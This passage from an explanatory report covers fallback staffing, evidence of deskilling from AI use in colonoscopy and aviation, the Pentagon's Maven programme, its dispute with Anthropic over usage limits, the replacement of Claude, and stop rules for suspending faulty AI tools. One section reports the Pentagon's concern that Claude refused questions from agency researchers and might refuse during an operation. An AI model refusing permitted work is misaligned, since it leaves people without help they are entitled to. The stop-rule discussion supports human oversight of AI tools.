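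The agency can also calculate how much of the work it could still do:

Share of work covered = staff × minutes each works ÷ minutes per case without the tool ÷ cases per day

The invented agency has ten reviewers and receives 5,000 cases a day. If a case takes 20 minutes without the tool, the reviewers can decide 240 a day, or about 5%. After five days, 23,800 people would be waiting. Managers will be tempted to keep a tool they know is faulty, because switching it off would immediately cause more visible harm.

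Some tools need hardly any fallback staff. Medicare could suspend WISeR and pay claims under the ordinary rules, because its regional contractors still process them. Work that someone has to do every day, such as reading scans, is much harder to hand back to people.

### Do people lose the skill?

The best-known evidence comes from four Polish endoscopy centres that in late 2021 began using software that marks possible polyps during colonoscopies. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it arrived with those in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The drop was plausibly between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.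 Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The comparison was not randomised, and Venet Osmani, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the centres also became much busier. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including 734 that used the software, which was 74% more than in the first. The extra work may have tired doctors and led them to miss more.

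Doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. Perhaps the doctors had got worse and the software made up only about half the loss. Or perhaps the workload or healthier patients lowered the later detection rates, both with and without the software. Repeating the study with a steady caseload could separate these explanations.

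Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over 2,000 procedures, so the doctors may instead have been looking less carefully. In an earlier laboratory study by Troya and colleagues (2022), doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when such software was on. A lapse in attention should be quicker to reverse than a lost skill, but it harms patients just as much when the software fails.

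Aviation has better evidence on which skills fade. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and turned off different parts of the automation. The pilots could still fly by hand and scan instruments fairly well, even those who rarely practised. They had much more trouble tracking the aircraft's position without the map display, working out the next step and recognising a failed instrument.

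The 747 simulator study tested only sixteen pilots, and a larger study by Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) found that hand flying suffers too. Long-haul pilots, who land less often, flew manual approaches less precisely than short-haul pilots. Still, the simulator results suggest that an agency should practise the tasks that take more thought. Target analysts, for example, need to practise building a file from raw sources and deciding what is missing from it, not just drawing boxes around vehicles.

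A hospital could switch its polyp software off one day a week, which would keep doctors in practice and let the hospital measure their skill. But if the software does find more adenomas, patients who come on that day get worse care. Having doctors look for polyps in recorded examinations avoids this problem, although it doesn't practise or test their ability to steer the instrument.

### Maven becomes a permanent programme

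On 9 March 2026, nine days after the Minab strike, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a *programme of record*, a formally approved purchase with its own line in the Pentagon's multi-year budget. The change was due by 30 September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Feinberg wanted Maven to have stable funding. Permanent status can also help oversight, since Congress can examine and cut a budget line more easily than scattered experiments.

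Several signs of dependence are already visible. The ceiling on Palantir's main Maven contract rose from $480 million in May 2024 to $1.3 billion a year later. The Pentagon has asked for $2.3 billion in 2027 for Maven and a related battle management system. CSIS estimates that Maven has about 80,000 users, though the estimate relies on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

Other parts of the armed forces are starting to rely on Maven's output. In March the head of the agency that analyses satellite images said that by June Maven would send commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence. The army exercises in which 20 people matched a cell of more than 2,000 can be read as a warning, because those 20 people cannot do the work by hand if Maven fails.

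### The dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The terms for defence work ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

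On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government bar a company's products from defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The judge later remarked that using the Act would imply the company was essential to national security, while the designation would imply it was a danger. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months to phase them out. The United States attacked Iran the next day.

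The Pentagon mainly argues that a commander must be able to rely on a tool during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate. The Pentagon cited a case in which Claude had not answered researchers at one agency, and said Anthropic had claimed that a potential operation would break its terms. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Thayer argues that a supplier creates uncertainty whenever it reserves control over lawful military uses. Hegseth also objected to a private company having a veto over the military.

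Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. The limits existed only in the contract, and the company could not enforce them technically or see directly how the department used the model. The refused questions came from health researchers using the ordinary commercial version, and the company worked with the agency to fix the problem. Anthropic had also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

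The Pentagon had good reason to want a supplier whose terms it could accept, and the California judge agreed that it was free to choose one. Hegseth went much further by barring defence contractors from any business with Anthropic, even non-military business, a ban that does nothing to make a model more dependable in battle.

The courts have split because the government used two different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the first law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers "any person". The majority held that the second law does not require bad intent, but the dissenting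 judge thought it does.

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and contracts, but the California court has blocked the broader ban. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

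### What replacing Claude involved

The Pentagon missed its August deadline and announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, a little over seven months after the order. The model was easier to replace than some analysts had feared when they estimated 18 months. But it was built into a system that forces relied on, so they kept using it through most of a war even though their government had banned it.

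Accounts differ on when Maven stopped using Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). People familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department was still using Claude in late September, including in operations against Iran, and several said it was embedded in Maven (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). Michael and the BBC's sources may have been describing different parts of the system. But if senior officials don't know where a model is running, they can't be sure of switching it off.

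Michael said that Maven's users prefer the newer ChatGPT and find Grok, from xAI, much faster than either. Neither remark is about accuracy. A new model may make different mistakes, so the Pentagon would need to measure again how many of them its reviewers catch.

Michael also called it a mistake to have relied on one model, whoever made it. The department now has several, which makes it less dependent on Anthropic and protects it if one supplier refuses, fails or falls behind. But Maven's users reach all of them through Palantir's software, and the department has made its dependence on Palantir more permanent. Replacing that software would also mean moving the data, the target lists and the strike orders.

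### Who should set the limits?

A supplier knows its model's weaknesses best and should be free to refuse a sale, but its refusal protects the public only until the government finds another supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers and that none of them had raised such concerns. The company could also loosen its terms, or make them unreasonably strict, without voters having a say.

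Ministries have to set the working limits, such as which targets need a fresh image, because they know the operations. But a ministry can waive its own rules when they become inconvenient. Courts can make it obey the law, but that role is narrow. In the two Anthropic rulings, the judges examined statutes, procedure and free speech, and did not have to decide whether a language model is reliable enough to kill people without human approval.

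The legislature should settle that question, because it can bind both suppliers and future defence secretaries. A bill that Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced in March would prohibit the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation. The House's defence bill for 2027 would extend the department's AI policy to software that influences target selection, which the directive on autonomous weapons largely leaves out. The Brennan Center's *The Military’s Use of AI, Explained* (2026) recommends that Congress require testing both before and during use. The failed attempts to defund WISeR suggest that Congress is too slow to switch off a faulty tool itself, but it can require agencies to have a rule for doing so.

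### Writing a stop rule

A stop rule specifies in advance what triggers a suspension, who may order it, what stops, what staff do instead and what evidence permits a restart. The entries below are illustrative.

| | Hospital sepsis alert | Target-recommendation tool |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The alert catches 22 or fewer of 50 audited sepsis cases in a month | Credible evidence that a strike on a recommended target caused grave civilian harm |
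| Who may order it | Any senior doctor on duty, or the patient safety lead | The commander, the head of the civilian-harm team or an inspector outside the command |
| What stops | Alerts on staff screens, while the model runs silently | Recommendations for similar targets, and approved strikes whose files share the suspected fault |
| What replaces it | A simple alert based on breathing, blood pressure and alertness, with extra nurse checks | Analysts who check each file by hand, up to a daily cap |
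| Restart | Engineers have found the cause, and the silent model catches at least 55 of the next 100 cases | Investigators have found the cause, the tool passes a test with planted schools and clinics, and someone outside the command agrees |

The hospital's numbers balance the risk of suspending a working alert against the risk of leaving a failing one in use. Suppose the alert normally catches 60% of sepsis cases. By chance, it would still catch 22 or fewer out of 50 in about 1.6% of months, so the hospital would suspend a working alert roughly once every five years. If the true rate fell to 40%, the rule would suspend it within the first month about 77% of the time. A stricter trigger would catch more failures but cause more needless suspensions. The restart test balances the same risks. A repaired alert would pass about 87% of the time, while one still catching only 40% of cases would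 almost never pass.

A monthly audit is too slow to catch a sudden failure, so the hospital should also monitor the daily number of alerts, as it would for drift. More people should be able to stop a tool than to restart it, because a needless stop usually does less harm than a faulty tool that nobody dares to switch off. But the simple alert in the Saudi trial reduced deaths, so patients may die if a hospital forgets to switch a good alert back on. The rule should therefore set a date for deciding whether to restart a stopped tool.

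### Suspending a targeting tool in wartime

The political analyst Brian Hudson proposes a stop rule for targeting systems. He wants Congress to make credible evidence of grave civilian harm trigger a temporary suspension of the system in comparable missions, an independent review of the data and approvals, and a public explanation of the system's part in the strike. He borrows the idea from software engineering, where a team whose software exceeds an agreed level of failures stops releasing new versions until it has fixed the cause.

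The serious objection is that suspending a tool in war also leads to deaths. If analysts find a missile launcher an hour later, it may already have fired at a city or base. By Hudson's count, Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, so switching the whole system off would have disrupted nearly the entire campaign. Staff working from printouts might also make more mistakes than the software did. The Pentagon's fear that Claude might stop working mid-operation applies equally to a badly planned suspension.

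This is a good argument against switching everything off, but not against a narrower rule. After Minab, commanders could have kept using Maven against launchers they were watching on live video, while delaying strikes on fixed sites near civilians until an analyst had looked at a recent image. The delay would have had a real downside, because some of those sites were probably headquarters directing attacks, but commanders could still have used a signed override for urgent targets.

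Suspending the software alone would not have been enough, because analysts working by hand from the same outdated database could have made the same mistake. The rule therefore has to pause action against the targets that share the fault, as well as suspend the tool that recommended them.

An enemy could also invent or exaggerate civilian deaths to trigger a suspension. The trigger should therefore depend on facts the attacker can check itself, such as whether its own weapon hit a civilian building. The American military reached a preliminary finding on Minab within 11 days, which is too long when forces are hitting hundreds of targets a day. An officer outside the command could instead compare the target file with recent images within 48 hours. At Minab, the play markings would have been enough reason to pause strikes on similar targets before anyone had counted the dead or assigned blame.

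The Pentagon would find the public explanation easiest to postpone, as it has with the Minab inquiry. Congress could make the explanation a condition of restarting the tool, which would give commanders who want it back a reason to finish the report. If publishing the full report would reveal sources while the war continues, the department could give it to the defence committees first and publish a summary by a date fixed in law.
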